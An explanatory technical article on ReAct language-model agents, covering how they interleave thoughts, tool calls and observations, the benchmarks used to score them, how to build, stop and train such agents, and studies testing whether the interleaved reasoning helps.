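# ReAct agents: how language models search by reasoning and acting, and how they judge the searches of others

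## The ReAct loop and the job of judging a search

ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, is a method that lets a language model look things up while it works on a problem. The model writes a short note about what it needs, calls a tool such as a search engine, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has an answer. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *ReAct* in October 2022 and tested it on question answering, fact checking, a text game and a simulated shopping site. The same loop can also check an answer that another system has produced.

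A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue any text it is given. The text it has at a given moment is its context, and it has nothing else to go on except what it learned in training. A language model cannot open a web page by itself, so it writes a request in an agreed format, called a tool call. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the context. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools and read what they return.

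ReAct has its own names for the parts of the loop. A thought is text the agent writes to itself; it changes the context and nothing outside it. An action is a tool call, such as a search, opening a page, or submitting the final answer. An observation is whatever the tool returns. The full record of thoughts, actions and observations in one run is the trajectory. Suppose someone asks whether the architect of the Sydney Opera House lived to see the building become a World Heritage Site. A short trajectory might run like this:

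| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the architect's name and the year of the listing. | Search for "Sydney Opera House" | Architect: Jørn Utzon. World Heritage Site since 2007. |
| 2 | The listing came in 2007. Now I need the year Utzon died. | Search for "Jørn Utzon" | Danish architect, born 9 April 1918, died 29 November 2008. |
| 3 | 2008 is later than 2007, so Utzon was still alive. | Submit "yes" | None; the run ends. |

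The agent could not have written the second search before the first result came back, because the question does not contain Utzon's name. The third thought compares two dates the agent already has and draws the conclusion that the last action depends on.

Search agents still work this way. In *LongSearchEval*, Liu, Li and Tan (2026) ran 16 models on 100 web search tasks under a shared controller, which logged written reasoning, a tool call and an observation in every round. The models' trajectories keep failed searches and candidates that the agent later dropped, and a page that would not load also counts as an observation.

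### The two practices that ReAct joined

Before ReAct, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting in language models separately. The reasoning half is chain-of-thought prompting, which *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) described. A prompt is the text a person gives the model to start from, and here it contains a few worked examples. In one of them, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the example shows that 2 cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then gets a new problem about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model replied 27 when the example gave only the answer, but when the example showed its steps, the model wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and reached the correct answer, 3 + 6 = 9.

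Wei and colleagues also had the model print a row of dots in place of the steps and, in another test, give its reasoning after the answer. Neither did much better than ordinary prompting. The gain seems to come from having the steps in the context, in words, before the model answers.

Chain-of-thought prompting works best on questions like the apple problem, which contain everything needed to answer them. It doesn't look anything up, so on the Utzon question a model would write much the same three lines with dates from memory. If it misremembered the listing as 2009, it would reason logically to the wrong answer, and nothing in the procedure would catch the mistake. Researchers call an invented or misremembered fact like this a hallucination.

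An action-only agent searches and reads but writes no reasoning in between. Yao and colleagues built one for comparison by removing the thoughts from their example trajectories. They said it resembled WebGPT, an earlier system that browsed the web to answer questions, though WebGPT had been trained further to do this and their agent relied on examples in the prompt. In one run, the action-only agent had the results of three searches in its context but could not combine them into the right answer. In another, set in a simulated house, it kept issuing commands as if the sink held a pepper shaker when there was none. Yao and colleagues chose both runs as illustrations, so they don't show how often this kind of failure happens.

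### Deep search, and five benchmarks

The Utzon question takes two searches, but a deep search task takes many. The agent has to find one thing to know what to look for next, often across dozens of pages, and some of its searches turn up nothing useful. There is no sharp line between the two kinds of task. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a study of how to evaluate search agents, sorts tests by the average number of actions a task requires, with fewer than 10 counting as short, 10 to 50 as medium, and more than 50 as long.

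Such tests are called benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Five appear often in work on ReAct and its successors.

For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers write roughly 113,000 questions that no single Wikipedia article answers. One question is about the earlier band of a musician, whom it doesn't name, who was in Mother Love Bone and died shortly before its album "Apple" came out. The article on Mother Love Bone identifies the singer, Andrew Wood, and an article on a different album names his earlier band, Malfunkshun. The paper calls Wood the bridge entity, meaning the one a reader must identify before they can answer the second half of the question.

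FEVER (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a dataset of 185,445 short claims that people wrote from Wikipedia sentences and often altered. The task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information to decide.

Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent can explore through typed commands. It has six types of task, such as finding an apple, washing it and putting it in the fridge. The agent has to search drawers and cabinets rather than look up information, and keep track of what it has already done.

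*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tests general assistants on 466 questions, each with one short correct answer. Answering them may require browsing the web, doing a calculation, or reading a spreadsheet or an image. An easy question asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial. A hard one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts and asks how many minutes another member of one astronaut's class spent in space. In 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) recorded 64.8% for an agent built on Claude Opus 4, on the 165 questions whose answers are public.

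BrowseComp, which OpenAI published in 2025, comes closest to pure deep search. Its 1,266 questions have short answers that are easy to check but very hard to find. The questions are seldom worded like the pages that answer them. *FALCA* (2026) describes how an agent must therefore keep rephrasing its searches and rule out candidates that fit only some of the clues. People wrote the questions, and *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that BrowseComp's makers checked that neither ChatGPT, with or without browsing, nor an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could solve them.

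Current agents solve about nine in ten BrowseComp questions. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, lists that model at 91.5% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 90.8%. Several agents working together can do better than one. R&D World (2026), using Anthropic's figures, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% alone and 93.3% in a group. Moonshot's downloadable Kimi K3 scores 91.2% according to Steel.dev, which collects published scores, so reaching this level doesn't require a closed model from a big American laboratory. Steel.dev also lists AREX-2, which has 27 billion parameters compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, at 84.0%.

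Small gaps between these figures mean little. When OpenRouter ran Claude Opus 5 itself in August 2026, its best set-up scored 89.0%, with a 95% confidence range of 86.2% to 91.3%, wider than the gaps between most of the leaders. The software around the model also differs, and this can change scores a lot. Steel.dev lists Alibaba's Qwen3.5 at 78.6% with one way of clearing out an overfull context and 69.0% with another. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, warns that its own BrowseComp comparison is not strict because of such software differences.

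The search engine matters as much. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) took 830 BrowseComp questions and replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so that every agent would search the same material. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a keyword search engine and 70.1% with one that matches by meaning. A deep search score therefore depends on the model, its search tool and its way of managing context, and anyone comparing two models should check that the rest was the same.

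### Why judging a search is a task of its own

BrowseComp is easy to grade because its questions come with stored answers. A language model compares the agent's short answer with the stored one and doesn't need to search. When a person asks a search agent a real question, there is no stored answer, so a judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether the agent's answer is correct. Some judges read only the text they are given, while others also search for themselves.

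A judge has to check an answer against evidence without knowing whether the answer is correct. Even when the correct answer is known, finding that evidence can take a lot of work, as the making of BrowseComp-Plus shows. Chen and colleagues needed documents to support each clue in each question, so they gave OpenAI's o3 model the question and the correct answer and asked it to find supporting pages. For 124 of the 1,266 questions, it supplied no usable evidence. Another 137 were dropped because at least one cited page could not be retrieved, in some cases because o3 had hallucinated the address. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours on the remaining 1,005 questions, about 24 minutes each, and confirmed 830. They required a document for every clue and could not always find one in reasonable time, so a question could be dropped even if its answer was correct.

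Longer answers take more work to judge. The systems that *Mind2Web 2* examined may work for an hour and take hundreds of actions before returning an answer of hundreds to thousands of words. Such an answer can contain nine correct claims and one false one, so a grader can't judge it with a single comparison to a stored phrase.

Answers also go out of date. One task in *Mind2Web 2* involves choosing furniture from IKEA's website within a budget, and because the shop's catalogue changes constantly, an answer key written in spring may be wrong by summer. GAIA deals with this by fixing dates in its questions. One asks for a standard as Wikipedia reported it in 2020, and another for a record as of August 2023. Yao and colleagues found that even HotpotQA, which is built on an encyclopedia, had questions whose official answers appeared to be out of date, so an agent could be marked wrong for giving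 the current fact.

An agent's answer typically includes links to its evidence, but a judge that receives only the answer does not have the text of the linked pages. It can tell whether a claim sounds plausible, but hallucinations usually sound plausible too. Opening the pages helps if they load. Liu and colleagues had their judge visit the pages an agent cited, and used a separate verdict, "unverifiable", for answers whose sources failed to load through no fault of the agent.

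Yao and colleagues had, in effect, already built a judge that searches before it rules for their FEVER test. The agent received a claim and no supporting text. It could search Wikipedia for an article, look up a phrase within the article, or finish with a ruling on the claim. One claim in FEVER is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. To rule on it, an agent has to find the article on the riots, learn that they happened in Los Angeles County, and then check how that county ranks by population. A search agent acting as judge follows the same procedure, except that it rules on another system's answer and searches the open web.

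FEVER claims are much easier to judge than the output of a modern search agent. They average about nine words and state a single fact, and the evidence comes from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. Even so, five annotators labelling the same claims reached an agreement score of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as proof. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to answer "not enough information" for the claim "Shakira is Canadian" if the evidence was a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, since a person can hold two citizenships.

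They also scored their own system in two ways. It chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but the figure fell to 31.87% when it also had to produce the correct evidence for every claim it labeled supported or refuted. Many of its correct labels therefore did not rest on the right sentences. Yao and colleagues scored only the label, both for the agent that searched and for the methods that never did, so a lucky guess counted as much as a label backed by evidence.

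## Building and running a ReAct search agent

A ReAct agent consists of a language model, a few tools, and a program that passes text between them. The program fits on half a page. The harder decisions are what the tools return, what the prompt includes, and when a run has to end.

### The loop, formally and in code

Yao and colleagues begin with the standard description of an agent in an environment. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ from a set of possible actions, A. It chooses on the basis of its context, which contains everything that has happened so far:

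cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The policy, written π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each action in that context. In a search agent, the language model is the policy, and the user's question can count as the first observation.

For an action-only agent, A contains tool calls and nothing else. ReAct enlarges it to Â = A ∪ L, where L is everything the model could write in ordinary language. A thought is an action from L. No tool receives it, so no observation follows, and its only effect is to add to the context:

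cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

In a thought, the agent can write down what the context only implies, such as the order of the two dates in the Opera House example. An action-only agent has to infer this without writing it down.

The larger set also makes a good policy harder to learn. The original Wikipedia agent had three commands but could write an unlimited number of sentences, and an agent starting from nothing would rarely find a useful one by trial and error. For their main experiments, Yao and colleagues therefore used a model that could already write sensible English, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM, without further training.

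Liu and colleagues split each round in two. The model writes a thought based on the history, then an action based on the history and the thought. In pseudocode:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + question
rounds  = 0

while rounds < LIMIT:
    thought = model(context)
    context = context + thought
    action  = model(context)
    context = context + action

    if action is finish(answer):
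        return answer

    if action is malformed:
        observation = error message + expected format
    else:
        observation = run_tool(action)    # may be "page not found"

    context = context + observation
    rounds  = rounds + 1

return fallback(context)
```

One call to the model usually produces both the thought and the action. If actions are plain text, the program must stop the model as soon as it has written one. Otherwise the model will go on to write the observation that normally follows an action, making up its own search results.

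The branch for malformed actions follows Liu and colleagues, whose program sends back the error and the correct format and counts the correction as one of the agent's rounds. The model also receives an error when a web request fails, so it can try another page. Alibaba's Tongyi team hid most such failures from its own ReAct agent (*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*, 2025). Its software retries a request that times out and switches to a backup search service if the main one fails. The team was training its agent on the results, and an unreliable search service would have made it hard to tell whether a bad run was the agent's fault. In everyday use, it makes sense to retry a slow page and tell the model when a page no longer exists.

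### What the tools return

The three systems give their agents quite different views of a page.

| | Yao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Tongyi team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a page | Search by article name; five similar names if there is no match | Titles, addresses and domains of up to 10 results | Title, snippet and address of the top 10 results for each of several queries |
| Reading it | First five sentences | 3,000 characters at a time by default, 5,000 at most | A summary written for a goal that the agent states |
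| Finding a phrase | The next sentence that contains it | Exact matches with the text around them | No separate tool |
| Other tools | Finish | List the links on a page | Python, Google Scholar, a file reader |

Yao and colleagues knew that better search tools existed, but they chose weak ones to imitate a person using Wikipedia and to make the model reason its way to the right article. Liu and colleagues also kept their tools weak, but to make each decision visible. Their search results have no snippets, and opening a page returns only details such as its title and length, so the agent has to ask for the text separately.

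In one run, Qwen3.7-Plus was looking for a conference venue in central London for 80 to 120 people. It found BMA House through a search, opened the venue's page, and read the first 3,000 of 10,376 characters, which gave the capacity as 10 to 320. It then searched the page for the word "delegate" and got four matches, one of them beside a list of rooms that hold 320 and 160 people. This took four tool calls. The Tongyi agent could have covered the last three with one visit whose stated goal was "capacity and delegate rates".

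The Tongyi tool saves calls and space, but a second model selects what the agent sees. If the summary leaves out a condition or gets a figure wrong, the agent cannot tell. Summaries suit a long exploratory search, while an agent that checks someone else's claim needs the page's own wording. Phrase search returns exact wording using few resources, but it finds only the phrase the agent types, so a search for "delegate" will miss a price list that says "per person".

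How much text to return also depends on how many rounds the agent should have. Models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a context holds a fixed number of them. The Tongyi team allowed 128 tool calls and 128,000 tokens per task, so an agent that used every call would have about 1,000 tokens per round for its thought, action and observation combined. A slice of 3,000 characters of English, roughly 750 tokens, would just fit, but the whole BMA House page, at around 2,600 tokens, would not. Long searches can fill the context even with small slices, and the loop itself then needs to be changed.

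### Instructions, examples and thoughts

Yao and colleagues taught PaLM the method with worked examples. They worked through six questions from HotpotQA's training set and three claims from FEVER's by hand, writing their thoughts next to each action. In these thoughts, they broke the question into parts, picked facts out of a page, compared dates, suggested another search, or stated the answer. Adding more examples didn't improve the results.

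Examples take up space in the context, and Yao and colleagues note that a complicated task with many possible actions may need more examples than will fit. A model can also learn unintended habits from them. One FEVER example tests the claim that the song "Beautiful" reached number two on the Billboard Hot 100 in 2003. The agent looks up "Billboard Hot 100" in the article, and the tool reports three matching sentences. The first says that the song peaked at number two but gives no year, and the agent then answers that there is not enough information. This matches FEVER's official label, but the agent never reads the other two sentences, and a model that imitates it may also stop after the first match.

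The Tongyi team's prompt contains no example trajectory. Instructions are enough because the model learned the ReAct loop in training. For a model that hasn't, or for an unusual set of tools, a few examples are worth the space. The prompt describes the agent's job, lists the tools, explains how to mark the final answer and gives the current date. The date is easy to forget, but without it the model can't tell which year "last season" refers to.

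Instructions can also guide how the agent words its searches. In *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a simulated search engine that returns a useful fact only when a query asks for one thing about one subject. If a query bundles several questions, the engine returns vague commentary instead. They designed the engine this way, so its behavior isn't evidence about Google, which may well find a page that already compares everything the agent wants. Still, if an agent pastes the whole question into the search box, its builder can tell it to ask for one fact at a time.

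The next choice is how often the agent should write a thought. Yao and colleagues used one before every action on HotpotQA and FEVER. A task in the household game ALFWorld can take more than 50 actions, so they wrote examples with only occasional thoughts and let the model decide when to write one. In one run the agent had to find a knife, clean it and put it on a countertop. It wrote a plan and a list of likely places, then made eleven moves through cabinets, drawers and countertops without writing another thought until it saw a knife. A web search is usually closer to HotpotQA, because each result can change what the agent should look for next.

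Written thoughts also let a person step in during a run. In another ALFWorld run, the agent was failing because one of its thoughts contained a false statement. Yao and colleagues deleted the statement and added a hint to a later thought, and the agent then finished the task. This is a single demonstration, but it works because thoughts are part of the context, so changing one affects every action that follows.

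A builder also has to decide how the model picks each word. Yao and colleagues had it always take the most likely one, and suspected that this was why some runs kept repeating the same thought and action. The Tongyi team added some randomness and a penalty for repetition. With randomness, the same question can end differently each time, so a single run is a poor guide to whether an agent can answer it. The Tongyi agent averaged 43.4% on BrowseComp over three runs, but at least one of the three runs was right for 59.6% of the questions.

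### When to stop

A run normally ends when the model submits an answer, but some runs would never submit one. Yao and colleagues set a limit of 7 steps on HotpotQA and 5 on FEVER because they found that more steps did not help. Of the runs that ended in a correct answer, only 0.84% took all 7 steps on HotpotQA and 1.33% took all 5 on FEVER. Other builders can choose a limit by running a sample of tasks with a high step limit and checking how many steps the correct runs take.

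Deep search needs a far higher limit on steps. The Tongyi agent could make up to 128 tool calls, and Liu and colleagues allowed 120 iterations. Their 16 models averaged between 18 and 36 recorded rounds per task. Recorded rounds don't correspond exactly to iterations, but the typical run clearly finished well short of the limit, which was mostly there to stop runaway searches. The program also had a soft threshold of 8 and a hard threshold of 14 for searches that had stopped making progress, and thresholds of 50 and 75 for the total number of searches.

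Limits of this kind don't help when an agent stops too early. Chen, Shen and colleagues found that search agents were good at combining evidence when they had all of it, but unreliable at judging whether they had enough and when to stop. Liu and colleagues used a program that rejected an answer if the agent had not yet read any text from a page, since a list of search results did not count as evidence. They flagged 11 of their 1,600 runs for answering too soon. This check catches only the worst cases, because an agent can pass it by reading one irrelevant paragraph.

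If the agent reaches the limit before giving an answer, the program can ask the model to answer from what is already in the context. Liu and colleagues did this. If the output was unusable, such as a stray tool call, their program could try up to two more times with the tools switched off, but only if the run had already gathered usable evidence. These further attempts produced the answers in 20 runs, and another 13 runs ended with a fallback response.

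Yao and colleagues switched to another method instead. They had noticed that ReAct kept closer to the facts, while chain-of-thought prompting was better at structuring an argument but often made facts up. To get a more dependable answer out of chain-of-thought, they sampled 21 answers to the same question, with some randomness in the wording, and took the most common one. This technique is known as self-consistency. Two back-off rules connect it to ReAct:

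```
Rule 1: search first
    answer = react(question, limit = 7)       # 5 on FEVER
    if there is no answer:
        answer = most common of 21 sampled answers

Rule 2: memory first
    samples = n sampled chain-of-thought answers
    answer  = most common answer in samples
    if answer appears fewer than n/2 times:
        answer = react(question)
```

With 21 samples, the second rule starts a search when the most common answer appears ten times or fewer. It treats disagreement among the samples as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer. The first rule did better on HotpotQA and the second on FEVER.

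The second rule saves searches, because the agent never looks up things the model seems to know. But all 21 samples can agree on the same misremembered fact, and the agent then skips the search that could have corrected it. Under the first rule, the agent answers from memory when its search has failed, and the reader can't tell from the answer that no page supports it. Liu and colleagues record where each final answer came from, and any program with a fallback should do the same.

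### A HotpotQA trajectory, thought by thought

In one of the six HotpotQA examples in Yao and colleagues' prompt, the agent has to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (a period of mountain building) extends into. The question doesn't name the area, so the agent has to identify it first.

| Step | What the thought does | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
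| 1 | Plans the search: find the article, then the area, then its elevation | Search[Colorado orogeny] | It was a period of mountain building in and around Colorado. |
| 2 | Notices that the text does not mention the eastern sector | Lookup[eastern sector] | The sector extends into the High Plains. |
| 3 | Records that the area is the High Plains and that its elevation is still missing | Search[High Plains] | The name refers to two different regions. |
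| 4 | Decides to search for the American region instead | Search[High Plains (United States)] | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet. |
| 5 | Takes the range from the text and states it as the answer | Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] | None; the run ends. |

The first thought matters most, because the other steps carry out its plan. The second and fourth thoughts follow results that lacked what the agent wanted. In both, the agent works out what is missing and tries something more specific instead of guessing or repeating the search. The fourth thought gives no reason for choosing the American High Plains, though the mention of Colorado makes the choice obvious.

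The prompt for the action-only agent contains the same five actions without the thoughts. It shows a search for "High Plains" followed by a search for "High Plains (United States)" without explaining why the second was necessary, so the model has to infer the reason.

A person wrote this trajectory, so it shows how the method should work. PaLM's own plans were not always as good. One question named nine performers in *Hairspray* and asked for the middle name of an actress who appeared with them. PaLM's first thought was to search for all nine. It looked up Harvey Fierstein, found that he was an actor and writer, and moved on to Linda Hart. Searching for the musical would have been a much more direct way to find the cast. Yao and colleagues counted the run as a reasoning error.

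### Structured tool calls and thinking between them

In the original ReAct, an action was a line of text such as "Search[High Plains]", and the program had to pick out the command and whatever was in the brackets. Most agents now use structured tool calls. The developer describes each tool by its name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts, and the model replies with an object in a fixed format. In the format that the Tongyi team uses, a search looks like this:

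```
{"name": "search",
 "arguments": {"query": ["Colorado orogeny eastern sector",
                         "High Plains elevation range"]}}
```

The format is JSON, a common way of writing structured data as text. The program can check that every required input is present before it runs the tool, and one call can carry several queries. The Tongyi agent's page-reading tool, for example, requires both an address and a goal describing what to get from the page. For the Python tool, the model instead leaves the inputs empty and writes the code after the JSON object, presumably because code has many quotation marks and line breaks, which are awkward to fit inside JSON.

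A model writes structured calls as text, so they can be malformed, and even a well-formed call can contain a useless query. The older style, text actions, is also still in use. Liu and colleagues turned off structured calling and used text actions for all 16 models so that the record would show every message and tool request in order.

The thoughts have changed as well. PaLM needed examples to show it when to write a thought and what to put in it. Today's reasoning models learn in training to work through a problem at length before they respond, and in an agent they can do this again after every observation. The loop is the same, but the developer no longer has to write example thoughts.

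A thought helps later steps only if it stays in the context, so a program that discards the model's reasoning after each call loses part of what makes ReAct work. Some providers also show developers only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. Liu and colleagues note that their records contain the reasoning text their program could log, not whatever else went on inside the model. A person reading a trajectory to find out why an agent went wrong may therefore not see everything that led to the error.

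### Training agents on trajectories

Training models to run the loop began with the ReAct paper. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, two smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, on 3,000 trajectories that had ended in a correct answer. The models learned to produce the whole trajectory, including the thoughts, from the question.

Yao and colleagues compared four methods on HotpotQA: answering directly, chain-of-thought, acting without thoughts, and ReAct. ReAct was the worst of the four when these models were only prompted with examples, and the best after fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with ReAct beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the 62-billion-parameter model fine-tuned the same way beat every prompting method on the full PaLM, which is almost nine times its size.

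Fine-tuning on direct answers or chain-of-thought helped much less, and those models soon got worse with more training. The ReAct and action-only models generally kept improving. Yao and colleagues argue that this is because training on answers teaches a model to memorize facts, some of them false, while training on searches teaches it how to look facts up, a skill that carries over to new questions.

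They chose trajectories only by whether the final answer was correct, so some of the ones they kept were right by luck. In one of their examples, the agent was asked whether the board game San Marco or the board game About Time came out first. It read about a district of Venice called San Marco, failed to find About Time, recalled a 2013 film of that name, and answered "San Marco". The answer was correct, but the agent had learned nothing about either game. A model trained on such a run learns to reason badly and answer anyway.

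The Tongyi team took the same idea much further. Its agent has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for each token, and the team trained it in three main phases. First, the team continued the model's general training on large amounts of artificial data about planning, reasoning over search results and choosing between possible next steps. The model then learned to imitate complete trajectories from strong open models, after the team had removed the poor trajectories. The team argues that imitation alone produces a model that copies what it has seen and doesn't explore, so the last phase was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts questions itself and learns from the results.

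This phase needs hard questions with known answers, which the team generated automatically. The team's software links facts from the web into a network, selects part of it, and makes the clues vaguer. One question starts with an unnamed military officer whose report on a mineral discovery led to a commemorative coin. It then follows the officer's unit through a war, a new name and a new division, and asks which regiment the unit changed places with in the 1930s (the 12th Cavalry Regiment).

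The model attempts each question several times and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The team's formula then subtracts the group's average reward from the reward R of each attempt:

advantage = R − mean(R)

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the thoughts and actions in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If all eight attempts are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The team therefore removed questions that the model always or never solved, and kept replacing questions as the model improved.

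The team left some failed attempts out of the calculation, such as those that ran out of space before giving an answer, because including every failure made training unstable. The agent's responses grew longer during training when it had room for 64,000 tokens, but got shorter when it had room for only 32,000. It also earned less reward overall with the smaller limit, because many of the questions needed a longer search than that limit allowed.

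The team trained its agent to use the original ReAct loop rather than a more elaborate design because it expects hand-built structure to become obsolete as models improve. On BrowseComp the agent scored 43.4%, compared with 30.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 12.2% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which ran as ReAct agents without this training. OpenAI's o3 scored 49.7%. The models differ in too many ways to credit the training with the agent's whole lead over DeepSeek and Claude. These results are from 2025, and the best agents now score far higher.

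*Youtu-LLM* (2025), a report on a small model, tests the first of these phases more directly. It compares versions of the model trained with and without 340 billion tokens of agent data, with comparable later training. The agent data improved performance on agent tasks by more than 6% overall, and a significant part of the gain came within the first 34 billion tokens.

An agent trained in this way is less flexible than one that learns from its prompt. To give PaLM a new tool, Yao and colleagues only had to write new examples. The Tongyi team says its training focused on particular instructions and a fixed set of tools, and lists making the agent more robust as future work. It is therefore safer to start with the prompt and tools the downloaded model was trained on, and to test it again after changing either.

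## Whether interleaving thoughts with actions helps

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with versions that lacked either its thoughts or its actions. They made these by deleting one or the other from their worked examples, then ran the same model, PaLM-540B, on the same tasks. The scores date from 2022 and current models do far better, but the comparisons show how much each part added for that model. Later studies have questioned whether the thoughts explain the improvement, and have run similar tests on models trained to reason.

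### The original comparisons

For HotpotQA, the table gives the percentage of answers that matched the official answer exactly. For FEVER, it gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Prompt | Thoughts | Searches | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | No | No | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain-of-thought | Yes | No | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain-of-thought, most common of 21 answers | Yes | No | 33.4 | 60.4 |
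| Action-only | No | Yes | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | Yes | Yes | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, then chain-of-thought if there is no answer | Yes | Yes | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Chain-of-thought first, then ReAct if the answers disagree | Yes | If needed | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct outscored the action-only agent, which searches without writing thoughts, by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER. Chain-of-thought prompting, which does no searching, beat ReAct by 2.0 points on HotpotQA but trailed it by 4.6 on FEVER, where a true claim and a false one may differ by a single detail that is worth looking up. On HotpotQA, PaLM also did better when it answered directly from memory than when it searched, with or without thoughts. This may be partly because the search tool was deliberately weak.

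Two points is a small difference, and Yao and colleagues gave no margins of error. Combining the methods helped more. With only three to five sampled answers, the combinations matched chain-of-thought alone with 21. Training also changed the order on HotpotQA, where ReAct came first after the team fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM.

The thoughts made a much bigger difference in the household game ALFWorld. Yao and colleagues wrote three example runs for each type of task and used them two at a time, in every order, which gave six prompts. They then removed the thoughts from the same runs to make six action-only prompts. Over 134 games, PaLM won 71% with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best action-only prompt. Picking the best of six inflates both scores, but even with the worst ReAct prompt, PaLM won 48%. Without thoughts, it often failed to break the goal into smaller steps or lost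 track of where things were.

A third version tested whether any text between the actions would help as much as ReAct's thoughts. Its thoughts only restated what the agent could see and what it still had to achieve, in the style of an earlier robot-planning system called Inner Monologue. They left out the plan and any common-sense guesses about where an object might be. The best of these prompts won 53% of games, so restating the feedback accounts for 8 of the 26 points by which ReAct beat the action-only agent, and the richer thoughts account for the other 18. The averages over all six prompts are closer, at 57% for ReAct and 48% for the restating version. The restating version also produced thoughts more often than ReAct, so the two differ in more than the content of their thoughts.

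Results were similar on WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.18 million real products. An instruction might ask for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140, and the agent has to search, open a product, choose its options and buy it. ReAct bought a product that met every requirement for 40.0% of 500 instructions, compared with 30.1% for the action-only agent and 59.6% for skilled human shoppers. The thoughts helped PaLM connect a messy product page to the request, for example by noting that a bench came in a suitable size and color.

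### Moving and replacing the thoughts

ReAct's examples contain thoughts, but they also show the model how to solve a very similar task. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* that ReAct's performance comes mostly from this similarity. They ran ReAct on ALFWorld with four newer models and changed only the examples in the prompt.

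To test whether thoughts need to come between actions, researchers put all the thoughts in each example before the first action. A second version also removed the names of objects and places, so "find a spraybottle" became "find the object". They then changed what the thoughts contained. One prompt reversed the order of the steps within each thought. Another replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase from prompt engineering that had nothing to do with the task. Two more showed failed actions instead of advice about what to do next, and one of these also explained the failure.

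The remaining prompts changed how closely the examples matched the task. One replaced the names of 36 objects and places with synonyms, such as "aerosolbottle" for "spraybottle". Others used examples with a different goal location and some pointless repeated actions, examples with the shortest possible solution, or examples of another type of task. The table gives the percentage of games won.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
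|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| **Placement of thoughts** | | | | |
| All thoughts first | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| All thoughts first, names removed | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| **Content of thoughts** | | | | |
| Uninformative phrase | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Steps in reverse order | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| Failed actions | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
| Failed actions, explained | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |
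| **Similarity to the task** | | | | |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
| Different goal location, repeated actions | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest solution | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |
| One example of each of the six tasks | 32 | Too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| One of the two examples from another task | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both examples from another task | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |

All three GPT models did better when the thoughts came before the actions instead of between them, and GPT-4's success rate rose from 23.3% to 43.3%. The uninformative phrase lowered GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate by a few points and did not lower the other two GPT models' rates. But when both examples came from another task, every model won less than 7% of its games. In a separate test, GPT-3.5-Instruct saw examples of putting one object somewhere and had to put two objects there, and its success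 rate fell from 52% to 9%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating a similar example, and that neither the content of the thoughts nor their place between the actions explains ReAct's success.

The finding about similarity is the strongest part of their case. It holds for all four models, and the drops are large. Putting the thoughts first didn't prevent them. GPT-3.5-Turbo still fell from 46.6% to 10.4% when both examples came from another task. An agent's prompt should therefore include an example of each kind of task it will face. With the prompt that covered all six kinds, the three models that could fit it scored within seven points of their results with the original prompt.

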